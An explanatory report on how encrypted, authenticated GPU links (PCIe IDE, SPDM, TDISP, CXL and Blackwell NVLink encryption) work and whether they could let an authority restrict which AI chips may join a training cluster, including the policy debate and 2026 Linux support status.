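# Using authenticated and encrypted chip-to-chip links to restrict which AI chips may connect

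## What would it mean for one AI chip to refuse another?

AI chips are processors suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of those in large data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is their leading designer. To train a large AI model, a company joins thousands of these chips with fast links so that they can work on it together. Recent chips can encrypt some of these links and check the identity of the device at the other end, called the peer. Manufacturers added these features for customers who rent machines and want to hide their data from whoever runs the machines. Some AI policy researchers would use the same hardware to make a chip open links only to peers that an authority had approved. Anyone who wanted a large cluster would then need that authority's permission.

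### Why the chips need fast links

A model consists of numbers called weights, and there are now too many of them to fit in the memory of any single chip. One Nvidia B200 GPU has 180 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB before counting the working data for training, so even eight of these GPUs cannot hold it. Engineers therefore split each layer of the model across several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, and the GPUs must combine their parts before any can start the next layer. This method, called tensor parallelism, makes the GPUs wait for one another many times in each pass through the model, and on a slow link they would spend most of their time waiting.

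One such group of GPUs would also take far too long to process the training data, so developers run many copies of the model at once, each on a different batch of text. Each copy uses its batch to compute a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry per weight, and the copies average their gradients before the next step. The copies exchange data less often than the slices of a layer do, so they can use slower links, but each exchange is large.

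In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a typical frontier developer needs more than 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip one generation older than the B200. They treat high-bandwidth connections as essential under current training techniques. The links are an attractive place to apply a rule because, although anyone can copy code and data, a chip that cannot exchange data quickly with thousands of others is of little use for frontier training.

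Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight B200 GPUs, is one example of where these links are used. Nvidia lists its other parts as two Intel processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, two NVSwitch chips, and eight network cards for reaching other servers. Vultr, a cloud company that rents out servers of the same eight-GPU design, lists the bandwidth between any two GPUs as 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s), counting both directions.

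| Link or part | What it connects | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express) | GPUs, network cards and storage drives to the CPUs | About 64 GB/s each way per GPU |
| CXL (Compute Express Link) | Memory or accelerators to a CPU, over the same wiring as PCIe, so that both sides can share memory. The parts list for this server has no CXL device | As PCIe |
| NVLink | Each GPU to the NVSwitch chips | 900 GB/s each way per GPU |
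| NVSwitch | Any of the eight GPUs to any other, by forwarding NVLink traffic | 14.4 TB/s in total |
| Data-center network (InfiniBand or Ethernet) | The network cards to other servers | Up to 50 GB/s each way per card |

Suppose GPU 0 has a partial result for GPU 5 in the same DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs. The data travels over NVLink to an NVSwitch chip, then over NVLink again to GPU 5. NVLink is a scale-up link, a very fast link that joins AI chips within one server or rack. To reach a GPU in another DGX B200, the data goes over PCIe to a network card and then onto the data-center network, at about one eighteenth of the speed. Clusters need both routes. NVIDIA bases its performance projections on 4,096 of these servers, or 32,768 GPUs, connected by an InfiniBand network. A rule that covered only NVLink would restrict which GPUs may connect within each server but would not restrict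 connections between servers.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

The simplest way to protect a link is with a symmetric key, a secret number that both ends use to scramble and unscramble data. Nvidia's GPUs use 256-bit keys with AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption algorithm, which hides the data and exposes any change to it. The sender combines the data, the key and a counter value it has never used with that key to produce the scrambled data and a short tag. The receiver, which has the key and keeps its own count, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Someone with a probe on the wire therefore cannot read the traffic or alter it unnoticed. Replaying an old message also fails, because the receiver's counter has moved on.

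Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) call the tag a digital signature in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper on these features. Strictly speaking, the tag is weaker than a digital signature because both ends hold the same key. Either end could have produced it, so it can't prove to an outsider which one sent the message.

The two ends still need to agree on a key without sending it over the wire. Nvidia's software uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its original form, two numbers $g$ and $p$ are public. One side picks a secret $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, and the other picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at $g^{ab} \bmod p$, from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper who copies both messages has no practical way to compute that value. However, the exchange by itself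 does not verify who is on the other end, so a chip could complete it with a stranger.

Engineers use public-key signatures to establish a device's identity. The signer has two matched keys, one private and one public. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate, signed with another key, states that the public key belongs to a particular device. Certificates form a chain. The manufacturer's top-level key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the individual chip, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer's key can check each certificate in turn, down to the chip's.

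All this depends on the chip's private key staying secret. The chip's other security checks rely on its root of trust, a component whose keys are fixed at manufacture. In Nvidia's GPUs, the root of trust includes an identity key that the company burns into the silicon. It works with a boot process that runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, so owners cannot simply load their own. Attestation builds on the same key. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number, the chip's identity, and measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier then compares the measurements with known good values.

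### Encrypting, identifying, reporting and refusing

Suppose one owner has two genuine GPUs, A and B, and a permit to connect eight chips. A already belongs to a connected group of eight, so B would be the ninth.

A and B run a key exchange and encrypt their link, so nobody on the wire can read the traffic. A then identifies B by checking its certificate chain and having it sign a random number. This confirms that B is a real B200 with a certain serial number and up-to-date firmware, so the link opens. Neither step checked the permit, so the owner now has a nine-chip cluster with encrypted, authenticated links.

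Reporting would alert someone to the ninth chip, but the link would still carry traffic. Chip A could sign a list of its peers, which a regulator could read if the owner passed it on. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia's management software gives operators detailed information on how their clusters are connected, so a cooperative owner can already provide much of this. They doubt that a regulator could rely on such software if the owner wanted to tamper with it.

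To refuse chip B, chip A must check B's identity against a rule and keep the link closed if B fails. The rule might list a fixed set of permitted peers or set an adjustable cap on their number. Someone other than the owner has to set the rule, and the owner must have no ordinary way to turn it off. A link can encrypt traffic and identify chips reliably without having any of these features.

Authenticated and encrypted links help once there is a rule about which chips may connect. Suppose chip A checked its peer's identity at startup and then exchanged unencrypted data. The owner could let an approved chip pass the check and then reroute the connection to chip B, which A is meant to refuse. If the check also produces the encryption key, rerouting fails because B does not have the key. For chips without the hardware to encrypt their fast links, O'Gara and colleagues suggest repeating the identity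 check at random moments, which they expect to be less secure.

Nvidia's current system contains a refusal of sorts. When a customer uses a GPU in its protected mode, programs start only after attestation succeeds, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. But this check is for the customer's benefit and verifies that the GPU is genuine and properly set up, so B would pass it.

The policy literature also distinguishes reporting from refusing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring (detecting what people use chips for), verification (proving that claims of compliance are true) and enforcement (constraining or penalizing those who do not comply). Refusing to open a link is enforcement, whereas reporting a signed list of peers belongs under monitoring or verification.

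### Whom the check has to withstand

Nvidia built link encryption as part of confidential computing (CC), hardware protection that keeps a customer's code and data hidden from the operator of the machine. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, CC is meant to prevent the operator's software from reading or altering what the customer runs, and to prevent basic physical attacks, such as inserting a device into the PCIe connection, from leaking anything. Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. That limit seems sensible for customers of a commercial cloud, because a cloud company would have to take its own servers apart to steal from a client, and it would lose a great deal of business if anyone found out.

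In confidential computing, the customer wants the check to work and can refuse to proceed when it fails. A peer restriction has to bind the owner of the chips, who may well also be the operator and the customer, as when a company trains its own model in its own building. An owner who wants to connect A and B does not want the check to work, has physical possession of both chips and the cables between them, and can spend months working on them. Only an authority somewhere else wants the check to work.

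Some threats that confidential computing can ignore matter for a peer restriction, because the chip's owner is now the party being restricted. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude an operator cutting a customer's network access, since the customer then loses service but no secrets. Under a peer restriction, however, an owner could cut a chip off from the authority so that it never receives notice that a permit has been withdrawn.

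Some devices already enforce rules against their own owners. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware stops owners from installing unauthorized applications. The report concludes that AI chips already have much of what this kind of governance needs. It also warns that commercial versions of these technologies typically do not have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate security. A blogger, struct (2024), compares the whole approach to digital rights management, the technical restrictions that publishers put on films and games. The comparison fits because those restrictions also have to hold against someone who has the device at home. But a large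 training cluster is worth far more than a film, and its owner can afford a laboratory for attacking the chips.

### Why some want a restriction and others object

Supporters argue that limiting connections would affect the activity that worries them and little else. O'Gara and colleagues want governments to be able to stop unauthorized actors from assembling chips into training supercomputers without interrupting smaller training jobs or the everyday running of models. They add that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, look to guarantees built into AI chips as a basis for international agreements, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes selling exported chips in fixed sets to prevent unauthorized training. Opponents object to any hardware restriction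 that users can't control. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such restrictions single points of failure and cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip of 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The post is aimed at switches that disable a GPU remotely, whereas a chip that refused a peer would still run alone. But anyone who stole or misused the authority's key could still break up other people's clusters. Foreign buyers may also stop trusting the chips. That worry has some basis, since Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a week before the post over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. O'Gara and colleagues themselves accept that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

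The current legislative fight in the United States is over chip location. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, and in November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposed the bill's mechanisms as untested and potentially infeasible, although Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could build them. The objection that the technology is untested applies more strongly to restricting which chips may connect. Ansari counts hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which draws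 on surveys of this kind, describes the enforcement ideas as largely policy proposals that nobody has yet turned into a buildable chip design.

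## How do PCIe and CXL devices identify each other and encrypt their link?

For most of its history, PCIe carried data between a server's CPUs and its other devices without encrypting it, and the CPU had no reliable way to tell a genuine device from a fake one. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) explains that few people worried about an attacker probing the wiring of a running server, because companies ran their own data centers with staff they trusted. Cloud computing made such an attack a more realistic concern, because customers now keep their data on machines that strangers maintain.

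Device makers can now add protection using three standards that work together. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, defines the messages a device uses to prove its identity and agree on keys. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates the packets on the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets the rules for how a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the host's software cannot read, accepts a device as trusted. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, wrote IDE and TDISP.

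Suppose a cloud company rents a customer a CVM with one GPU on an Intel server. Intel (2025) sets out the sequence in its specification for TDX Connect, the company's version of these protections. Four pieces of software take part:

- The cloud company's host software runs the virtual machines. The customer does not trust it.
- The host's security manager handles the keys. On Intel servers it is a protected module on the CPU, and on AMD servers it is firmware on a separate coprocessor.
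- The GPU has its own security manager, in its firmware.
- The customer's software runs inside the CVM.

| Step | Who starts it | Who checks what | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the GPU (SPDM) | Host software | The host's security manager collects the GPU's certificates and a signed report on its firmware | Host software, or either security manager if a message is wrong |
| Install link keys (IDE_KM) | Host software | The GPU checks that the request is well formed | Host software, or either security manager |
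| Carry encrypted traffic (IDE) | Host software | Each port checks the tags on the packets it receives | Host software, or either port if a tag is wrong |
| Lock the GPU's settings (TDISP) | The CVM, through host software | The GPU checks its own settings | Host software or the GPU |
| Start trusted use (TDISP) | The CVM, through host software | The CVM checks the GPU's identity, firmware and settings | The CVM, host software or the GPU |

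The host encrypts the link before the confidential virtual machine (CVM) decides whether to trust the GPU. An encrypted link therefore shows that the GPU completed the protocol, but not that anyone approved the GPU.

### Proving identity through a mailbox

When the server powers on, host software scans the PCIe connections and gives each device an address. It also reads each device's configuration space, a block of registers that describes the device and controls its settings. A GPU that supports SPDM over PCIe lists a Data Object Exchange (DOE) mailbox there. Host software writes a request into the mailbox and later reads the GPU's reply from it. The GPU cannot start an exchange itself.

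The mailbox itself has no encryption. In Intel's design, the host's security manager composes each request, and host software merely copies it into the mailbox and copies the reply back. Host software can drop or delay these messages, but once the two security managers share keys it can no longer read or forge them. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The two security managers settle on a protocol version, list the features each supports and choose their cryptographic algorithms.
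2. The host's security manager fetches the GPU's certificate chain, which normally leads back to the manufacturer.
3. The two sides run a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on secret keys. The GPU signs a record of the messages so far, using the private key that matches its certificate.
4. A closing message confirms that both sides derived the same keys. They encrypt later messages in the session with AES-256-GCM.
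5. The host's security manager requests the GPU's measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings, and the GPU signs them.

SPDM also has a separate challenge, in which the host sends a random number and the device signs it. *SPDM & Device Attestation*, a Linux Plumbers Conference slide deck for Linux developers, describes using this challenge to establish a device's identity before retrieving its measurements. Intel's sequence omits the challenge because the signature in the key exchange already establishes the device's identity.

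The GPU signs its measurements even though the session already protects them. Intel's reason is that different parts of a device may handle the measurements and the session. The root of trust makes the measurements and holds the signing key, while less trusted firmware may run the SPDM session. The signature stops that firmware from inventing measurements, so the verifier has to trust only the root of trust. This would also matter for a restriction on which chips may connect, because an owner trying to get around it might well attack the ordinary firmware first.

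Host software keeps a copy of the certificates and measurements and passes it to any CVM that later requests the GPU. The CVM can detect tampering because the host's security manager stored a hash of the original. The copy may be out of date, so a customer who wants current information can send a fresh random number, which the GPU signs together with new measurements.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) lists two alternatives to certificates: a public key installed in advance, and a pre-shared key, which is a secret that both sides hold before they first connect. Neither side can finish the exchange without the pre-shared key, so completing it confirms that both have the key. This comes close to a test of group membership, although anyone who extracted the key from one chip could pass as a member.

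### The GPU does not normally check the host

Solomon writes that PCIe's authentication feature, which uses SPDM, can authenticate both parties. The standard does allow this, but in the sequence Intel publishes, the host's security manager requests the GPU's certificates and the GPU never requests the host's.

SPDM also lets the GPU check the host's identity. The GPU cannot start an exchange, so it indicates in a reply that it has a request. The host then fetches that request, answers it and sends its own certificates. DMTF calls these encapsulated requests. Both sides must have declared support for mutual authentication at the start, and the standard does not require either to do so. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides likewise list mutual authentication only as "supported".

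Leaving out the GPU's check of the host makes sense for cloud customers. They need to know that the GPU is genuine before they send it private data, but the GPU holds none of their secrets yet, so connecting to the wrong host would expose little. However, if an owner moved the GPU to a server that no authority had approved, it would answer the new host's requests in the same way. A chip that had to refuse unapproved peers would need the optional half of the protocol and a rule for which certificates to accept.

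### Whoever installs the keys chooses the pair

SPDM gives the two security managers a private channel, but the GPU's ordinary traffic does not go through it. That traffic needs hardware encryption at full link speed, with separate keys. The two ports that share a set of these keys form a stream, usually between a device and a root port, which is a PCIe port on the CPU.

Kardashevskiy (2025), in *Re: [PATCH v2 08/11] PCI/IDE*, a message to other Linux developers, quotes the PCIe specification's example of setting up a stream. System software first writes the stream's settings into both ports. The keys then go to the device over the SPDM session, using IDE's key-management protocol, IDE_KM. Finally, system software sets an enable bit in the ports' registers. The specification strongly recommends installing the keys before setting that bit but permits the opposite order. This leaves room for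 incompatibility, and writing everything at once worked on one of Kardashevskiy's devices but failed on another.

CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM* shows what a device receives. The document is a guide for chip designers who use Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. The key-programming command carries:

- a stream number and a port number
- a 256-bit key
- a 64-bit initialization vector, from which the packet counter starts
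- a few bits saying which key set the key belongs to, whether it is for sending or receiving, and which class of traffic it covers.

PCIe divides traffic into three classes, roughly writes, reads and the replies to reads. Each class has a separate key for each direction, so a full set has six keys. The host uses one group of commands to load keys and another to tell the device to start or stop using a set. There are two sets, so the host can load new keys while the old ones are still in use.

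None of these fields identifies the device at the other end. The GPU receives a key and uses it without proof of which other device received the same key. It also could not easily refuse an unauthorized partner, because the command in the Caliptra interface has no result code for that case. The possible results are success, incorrect length, unsupported port, unsupported value and unspecified failure.

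The stream's settings contain the partner's PCIe address, which is useful for routing packets but doesn't prove the partner's identity. Host software assigns the address when the server starts, and a different device in the same slot could receive the same one.

Whoever controls the key installation therefore decides which ports can communicate. Under TDX Connect, host software selects the device, and the host's security manager installs matching keys in the GPU and the root port. Owners cannot always bypass the security manager. Only one processor architecture publishes a way for an operating system to install keys in the root port, as Williams notes in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (2025), a request to add support for these features to Linux. On the other architectures, the keys must go through code from the processor's maker. An authority could in principle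 have that maker add a check on which device is selected, but today the security manager will install keys for any compatible device the host software selects.

PCIe allows an encrypted stream between two GPUs, but the Linux code that Kardashevskiy discusses only pairs a device with the root port above it. Suppose GPU A should refuse GPU B, and both are in one Linux server. Each has an encrypted stream to the CPU, so data can travel from A to B through the CPU's memory without either GPU receiving any evidence that the other exists. Similarly, a PCIe stream to a network card ends at the card, so a GPU that checked its network card would learn nothing about a GPU in another server.

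### What a switch can read

Once the stream is running, the sending port encrypts each packet's contents with AES-GCM and computes a tag over the whole packet, including the header, according to the chip-design company Cadence. Both ports keep a counter for each class of traffic. If a port finds a wrong tag, it stops treating the stream as secure. Ports can also use one tag for several packets to save bandwidth. The scheme has had flaws, including a missing check that could let an attacker reorder packets. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, reports that PCI-SIG has issued a draft fix.

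Many servers have a PCIe switch between the CPU and its devices, and the type of stream determines how much of the traffic the switch can read.

A link stream runs between two directly connected ports. If a switch sits between the CPU and the GPU, the CPU has one link stream to the switch, and the switch has another to the GPU. The switch decrypts each packet and encrypts it again with different keys, so it can read everything, and both ends have to trust it. However, Solomon points out that if an attacker inserts a switch between two devices that should be directly connected, the devices will fail to establish the secure connection.

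A selective stream is encrypted from end to end, and any switches along the way forward the packets unchanged and never have the keys. An attacker who controls a switch can copy or drop packets but can't read their encrypted contents. The headers stay readable because the switch needs the addresses to route packets, so the attacker can see which devices are communicating, what kinds of request they send, and how much data moves and when. An optional feature encrypts part of the header, but the fields needed for routing stay readable.

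Intel uses selective streams so that customers do not have to trust the switches. A restriction on peers would probably use them for the same reason. With link streams, the GPU could check only the switch it was connected to, and the switch would have to enforce the rule on everything beyond it.

### How a customer's machine accepts a GPU

Even when the link is encrypted, Intel's hardware by default treats every PCIe device as untrusted and blocks it from the CVM's private memory. The CVM must therefore encrypt data and copy it into memory that the host shares with the device, then do the reverse for data coming back. This extra copying, known as bounce buffering, slows down GPUs in particular. TDISP lets the CVM accept the GPU as trusted, so that the GPU can use the private memory directly.

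The customer may accept only a slice of the GPU. PCIe lets one physical device present itself as several virtual ones, and TDISP keeps track of each slice separately, although all of them share the device's SPDM session and default stream. Each slice is in one of four states:

- **Unlocked.** Host software can still change the settings. The CVM should not place confidential data on the GPU, and the GPU rejects memory requests from the CVM.
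- **Locked.** The CVM has requested the GPU, and host software has had the security manager send a lock command. The GPU checks that its settings meet the security requirements before it locks them. If anyone changes them afterwards, it moves to the error state.
- **Run.** The CVM has accepted the GPU, and the two can use each other's private memory.
- **Error.** The GPU has detected a security violation or a forbidden change. It must not expose the customer's data, and it rejects memory requests from the CVM.

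The customer's CVM decides whether to accept the GPU while the GPU is in the locked state, before it can enter the run state. Host software gives the CVM the GPU's certificates and measurements, along with a report of the locked settings. The CVM checks that these match the hashes that the host's security manager stored, then checks whether it trusts the manufacturer, the firmware is current, and the settings are safe. If the CVM accepts the GPU, it approves the GPU's access to its memory, and the security manager sends the start command. The GPU then marks its packets as trusted, and the CPU allows only packets with this mark into private memory. If the CVM rejects the GPU, the GPU never enters the run state.

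Intel states that host software can detach any device from a CVM at any stage and shut down the SPDM session and the encryption. The CVM can also ask host software to detach the GPU, but Intel warns that the CVM should check for itself that the GPU is detached, because it might otherwise reuse memory that the GPU could still read.

The CVM's decision to accept or reject a GPU is the closest PCIe comes to refusing a peer based on its identity. It protects the customer very well, but it would do much less to restrict an owner who trains a model on its own machines. That owner also writes the CVM's acceptance rule, so it could approve every genuine GPU, or it could run the GPUs without a CVM. TDISP has no equivalent step in which the GPU accepts or rejects the CVM or the other GPUs it serves.

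### What CXL adds

CXL runs over the same wiring as PCIe but carries three kinds of traffic. Its input and output traffic works like PCIe's and uses the same IDE encryption. Of the other two kinds, one lets a device cache the CPU's memory, and the other lets the CPU use the device's memory like its own. Both move in small fixed-size units called flits, which CXL encrypts with a separate version of IDE, also based on AES-GCM.

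The CPU often has to wait for data from memory, so even a short delay for checking tags can slow it down. CXL therefore offers two modes. In containment mode, the receiver holds a group of flits until their tag has arrived and passed the check, so it never acts on altered data. Skid mode is faster because the receiver uses the data immediately and checks the tag afterwards, but the processor may act on altered data before the check fails, and the system then has to limit the damage.

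CXL's cache and memory encryption covers only one hop, so a CXL switch has to decrypt this traffic, just as a PCIe switch does with link streams. Cadence gives the same setup sequence for CXL and PCIe: authenticate over SPDM, install the keys, configure the connection and start the stream. As with PCIe, the party that installs the keys chooses which two devices to pair.

TDISP also applies to CXL devices. In 2023, Solomon reported that the CXL Consortium was working on extensions for cases that TDISP does not handle. Version 3.1 of the CXL standard, published later that year, added a security protocol for memory devices that CVMs use. For now, CXL has little effect on which GPUs may connect, since a server like the DGX B200 has no CXL device on its parts list.

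### Which systems support this in 2026

Linux support is a better guide than published standards to what operators can actually switch on, because most data-center servers run Linux. Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, added support for PCIe link encryption, according to Kernel Newbies (2026), a site that summarizes Linux releases. Williams writes that three vendors had built implementations by December 2025, but the request to merge the code into Linux included only AMD's, for its SEV-TIO technology.

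That first version lets the host encrypt the link and does little more. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases for the shared Linux work:

1. The host encrypts the PCIe link.
2. The CVM can lock and accept a device.
3. The device and the CVM can use each other's private memory.
4. The CVM can check the device's certificates and measurements.

The February patches cover the second phase for AMD. The user accepts a device by writing 1 to a file. Developers left the identity check for last, so at this stage the code lets a CVM accept a device whose certificates it has not examined.

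Williams says that the merged code authenticates devices using certificates, but Poirier, a Linux kernel developer, says in *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption* (2025) that it does not support device authentication yet. They are probably describing different layers. AMD's firmware uses the device's certificate to set up the SPDM session, but Linux does not compare that certificate with a list of ones it trusts. A separate set of patches by Lukas Wunner does make that comparison. Poirier found that Wunner's patches and the merged code could not yet run together and proposed combining them, with the check after the lock and before acceptance.

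Intel's support has taken longer. Patches posted in March 2026 (Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*) covered only link encryption and were aimed at Linux 7.1, a schedule Xu called "quite aggressive". *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* (2026), the request to merge Intel's confidential-computing changes for the following version, does not mention link encryption in its summary. Developers were still discussing the March patches on 4 July, when Tng (2026) replied to one of them. Support for Intel's link encryption had therefore probably not reached the main version of Linux by that summer.

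Arm's equivalent is part of its Confidential Compute Architecture. In August 2025, Arm's Linux patches for assigning devices to CVMs were still a first request for comments, according to *[PATCH v5 00/10] PCI/TSM* (2025). Williams expected the Intel and Arm code to follow AMD's within a release or so, which proved optimistic at least for Intel. Cloud companies don't have to wait for the main version of Linux, because AMD publishes its unfinished code and an operator with enough engineers could run it.

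It is harder to establish which GPUs use TDISP in practice. Nvidia markets Blackwell as the first GPU capable of TEE-I/O, the industry's term for these trusted device connections. Its older Hopper GPUs don't use IDE or TDISP. Instead, Nvidia's driver inside the CVM sets up an SPDM session with the GPU, then encrypts data in software and passes it through shared memory, a method called bounce buffering. Neither Williams nor Kardashevskiy names a GPU, and with Linux support still incomplete in 2026, many Blackwell customers may be using the older method too. Both methods protect the path between a GPU and the CVM on the CPU, but the GPUs in a DGX B200 exchange most of their data with one another over NVLink.

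## What does NVLink encryption on Blackwell protect, and what does it check?

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, could encrypt data they exchanged with the CPU but not data they sent one another over NVLink. Blackwell added NVLink encryption (NVLE), which hides this traffic from anyone who controls the switches or attaches a probe to the wiring. Restricting which GPUs may connect depends more on who decides that two GPUs should share a key and how they get it. Nvidia has publicly explained fairly well who groups the GPUs, but very little about how the keys reach them.

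### On Hopper, one customer takes all eight GPUs

Running several Hopper GPUs in confidential mode requires a setting called Protected PCIe. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as working only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, with all eight GPUs assigned to a single CVM. The CVM and the GPUs encrypt the data they send each other over PCIe, but the GPUs exchange data over NVLink unencrypted. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the protected group also includes the four switches, so attestation covers their configuration as well as the GPUs'.

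Other customers have no GPUs on those switches, so their software can't reach the unencrypted traffic. Someone with a probe could still read it. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, acknowledges this and describes it as an explicit trade-off between performance and security, but argues that the attack would be awkward. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that decodes it may be hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the probe might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice.

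An owner trying to evade a restriction on peers wouldn't need such equipment, because they could reroute the unencrypted link after an approved GPU passed the identity check. Hopper's NVLink is therefore a poor way to restrict which GPUs can connect, however good the attestation is.

### Blackwell encrypts NVLink and shares the switches

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 says that Blackwell encrypts NVLink and that up to eight GPUs can be assigned to one CVM. However, release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) limited Blackwell to one GPU per CVM and called the limit temporary. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user whose eight GPUs showed no NVLink connection was told to wait for a later release. A user then confirmed that eight B200s were working with encrypted NVLink on version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.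 NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists the B200 and the newer B300 as supporting encrypted groups of up to eight GPUs.

According to the same forum thread, the encryption hardware is in NVLink itself and runs at close to the link's full speed. The connection to the CPU has lagged behind. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing the driver 590 release notes, that Hopper and Blackwell both still send encrypted data to the CPU through bounce buffers.

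Encrypting NVLink also changes who has to trust the switches. On Hopper, the customer's CVM controls the switches as well as the GPUs. On Blackwell, the cloud company keeps control of the switches and can divide them among several customers, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a set of tests by two researchers at Phala Network. If the GPUs encrypt their traffic end to end, a switch needs to read only enough of it to forward it.

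NVSwitch chips normally do more than forward data, and some of these functions fail if the switch doesn't have the encryption keys. A switch can normally add up partial results from several GPUs as they pass through, but it can't do this if it can't read the numbers. It can also duplicate one GPU's data for several others, which is called multicast. This fails if each receiver has a different key, because only one of them could read the encrypted copy.

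The public evidence that Blackwell's confidential mode disables these features is weaker than the reasoning for why it would. gentic.news, a site that publishes AI-assisted reports, says that the mode turns off multicast. An NVIDIA operations guide (2025) lists the multicast functions as unsupported for single GPUs and for Protected PCIe, but has no column for groups of Blackwell GPUs. Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption can't be the only reason NVIDIA omits multicast.

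### How a confidential GPU starts up and gets its first keys

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University give the best public account of this process. Nvidia documents little of it, so they intercepted the messages between Nvidia's software and an H100, a Hopper GPU, and compared them with Nvidia's patents and open-source code. They tested one GPU at a time because their server did not yet support confidential mode across several.

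The process has roughly these steps:

1. A small security processor on the GPU starts from code fixed in the chip. On some boards, a separate root-of-trust chip made by Microchip also checks this processor's firmware.
2. The driver in the customer's CVM sends the GPU the firmware for its main control processor. The security processor runs the first part only if it carries a valid Nvidia signature, and that part then checks the rest.
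3. The driver and the control processor run an SPDM key exchange and end up with a shared master secret.
4. Both sides derive session keys from the master secret.
5. The GPU raises a firewall that blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers.
6. A verifier in the CVM checks the GPU's certificates and requests a signed report with 64 measurement records, which it compares with Nvidia's reference values.
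7. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready, and programs can run.

The GPU derives the key that signs the report by combining its burned-in secret with measurements of its firmware. It then certifies this signing key with the identity key that Nvidia burns into the chip. Different firmware would therefore produce a different signing key. This would help restrict which chips may connect, because an owner who managed to run altered firmware could not sign reports with the original firmware's key.

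In step 4, an H100 and the driver derive 44 keys, all for traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Six protect commands, memory transfers and error reports between the CPU and the GPU's control processor. Another six protect work that the CPU sends to a second security processor, and 32 protect bulk copies between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues present this list as complete, and it includes no key for traffic between two GPUs.

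The keys last only as long as the session. The driver destroys the keys if it shuts down, and according to NVIDIA's operations guide, the GPU will not start another session until a reset has wiped it. This protects the previous user's data, and it also means the owner can always start a new session on a clean GPU.

Gu and colleagues also looked for gaps in the protection. The firewall works well. When they read the whole 16-megabyte register space in confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. The other 1,042 fields returned other values, and Nvidia doesn't document what most of the registers do. They found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue's headers and position markers readable. A malicious host could change the markers to repeat, reorder or skip commands. That could matter if an authority ever sent a GPU instructions through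 the same channel, because an owner would have a motive to skip a command to drop a peer.

### How two GPUs agree on an NVLink key

None of this explains how GPU 0 and GPU 5 get a key for the traffic between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the key exchange between the driver and a GPU, then simply state that Blackwell encrypts NVLink. Neither their white paper nor Nvidia's operations guide explains:

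- which component creates the NVLink keys
- whether each pair of GPUs has its own key or the whole group shares one
- whether the GPUs check each other's certificates
- whether the switches have any of the keys.

Gu and colleagues discuss what such a system would need, but they have not tested one. They say each pair of GPUs must have its own keys. A group of $n$ GPUs has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for a server with eight GPUs and 2,556 for a rack with 72. In their sketch, the sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a small unprotected area of memory, and the receiving GPU copies it and decrypts it into its protected memory. Blackwell may well work differently, since it has encryption hardware in the link itself.

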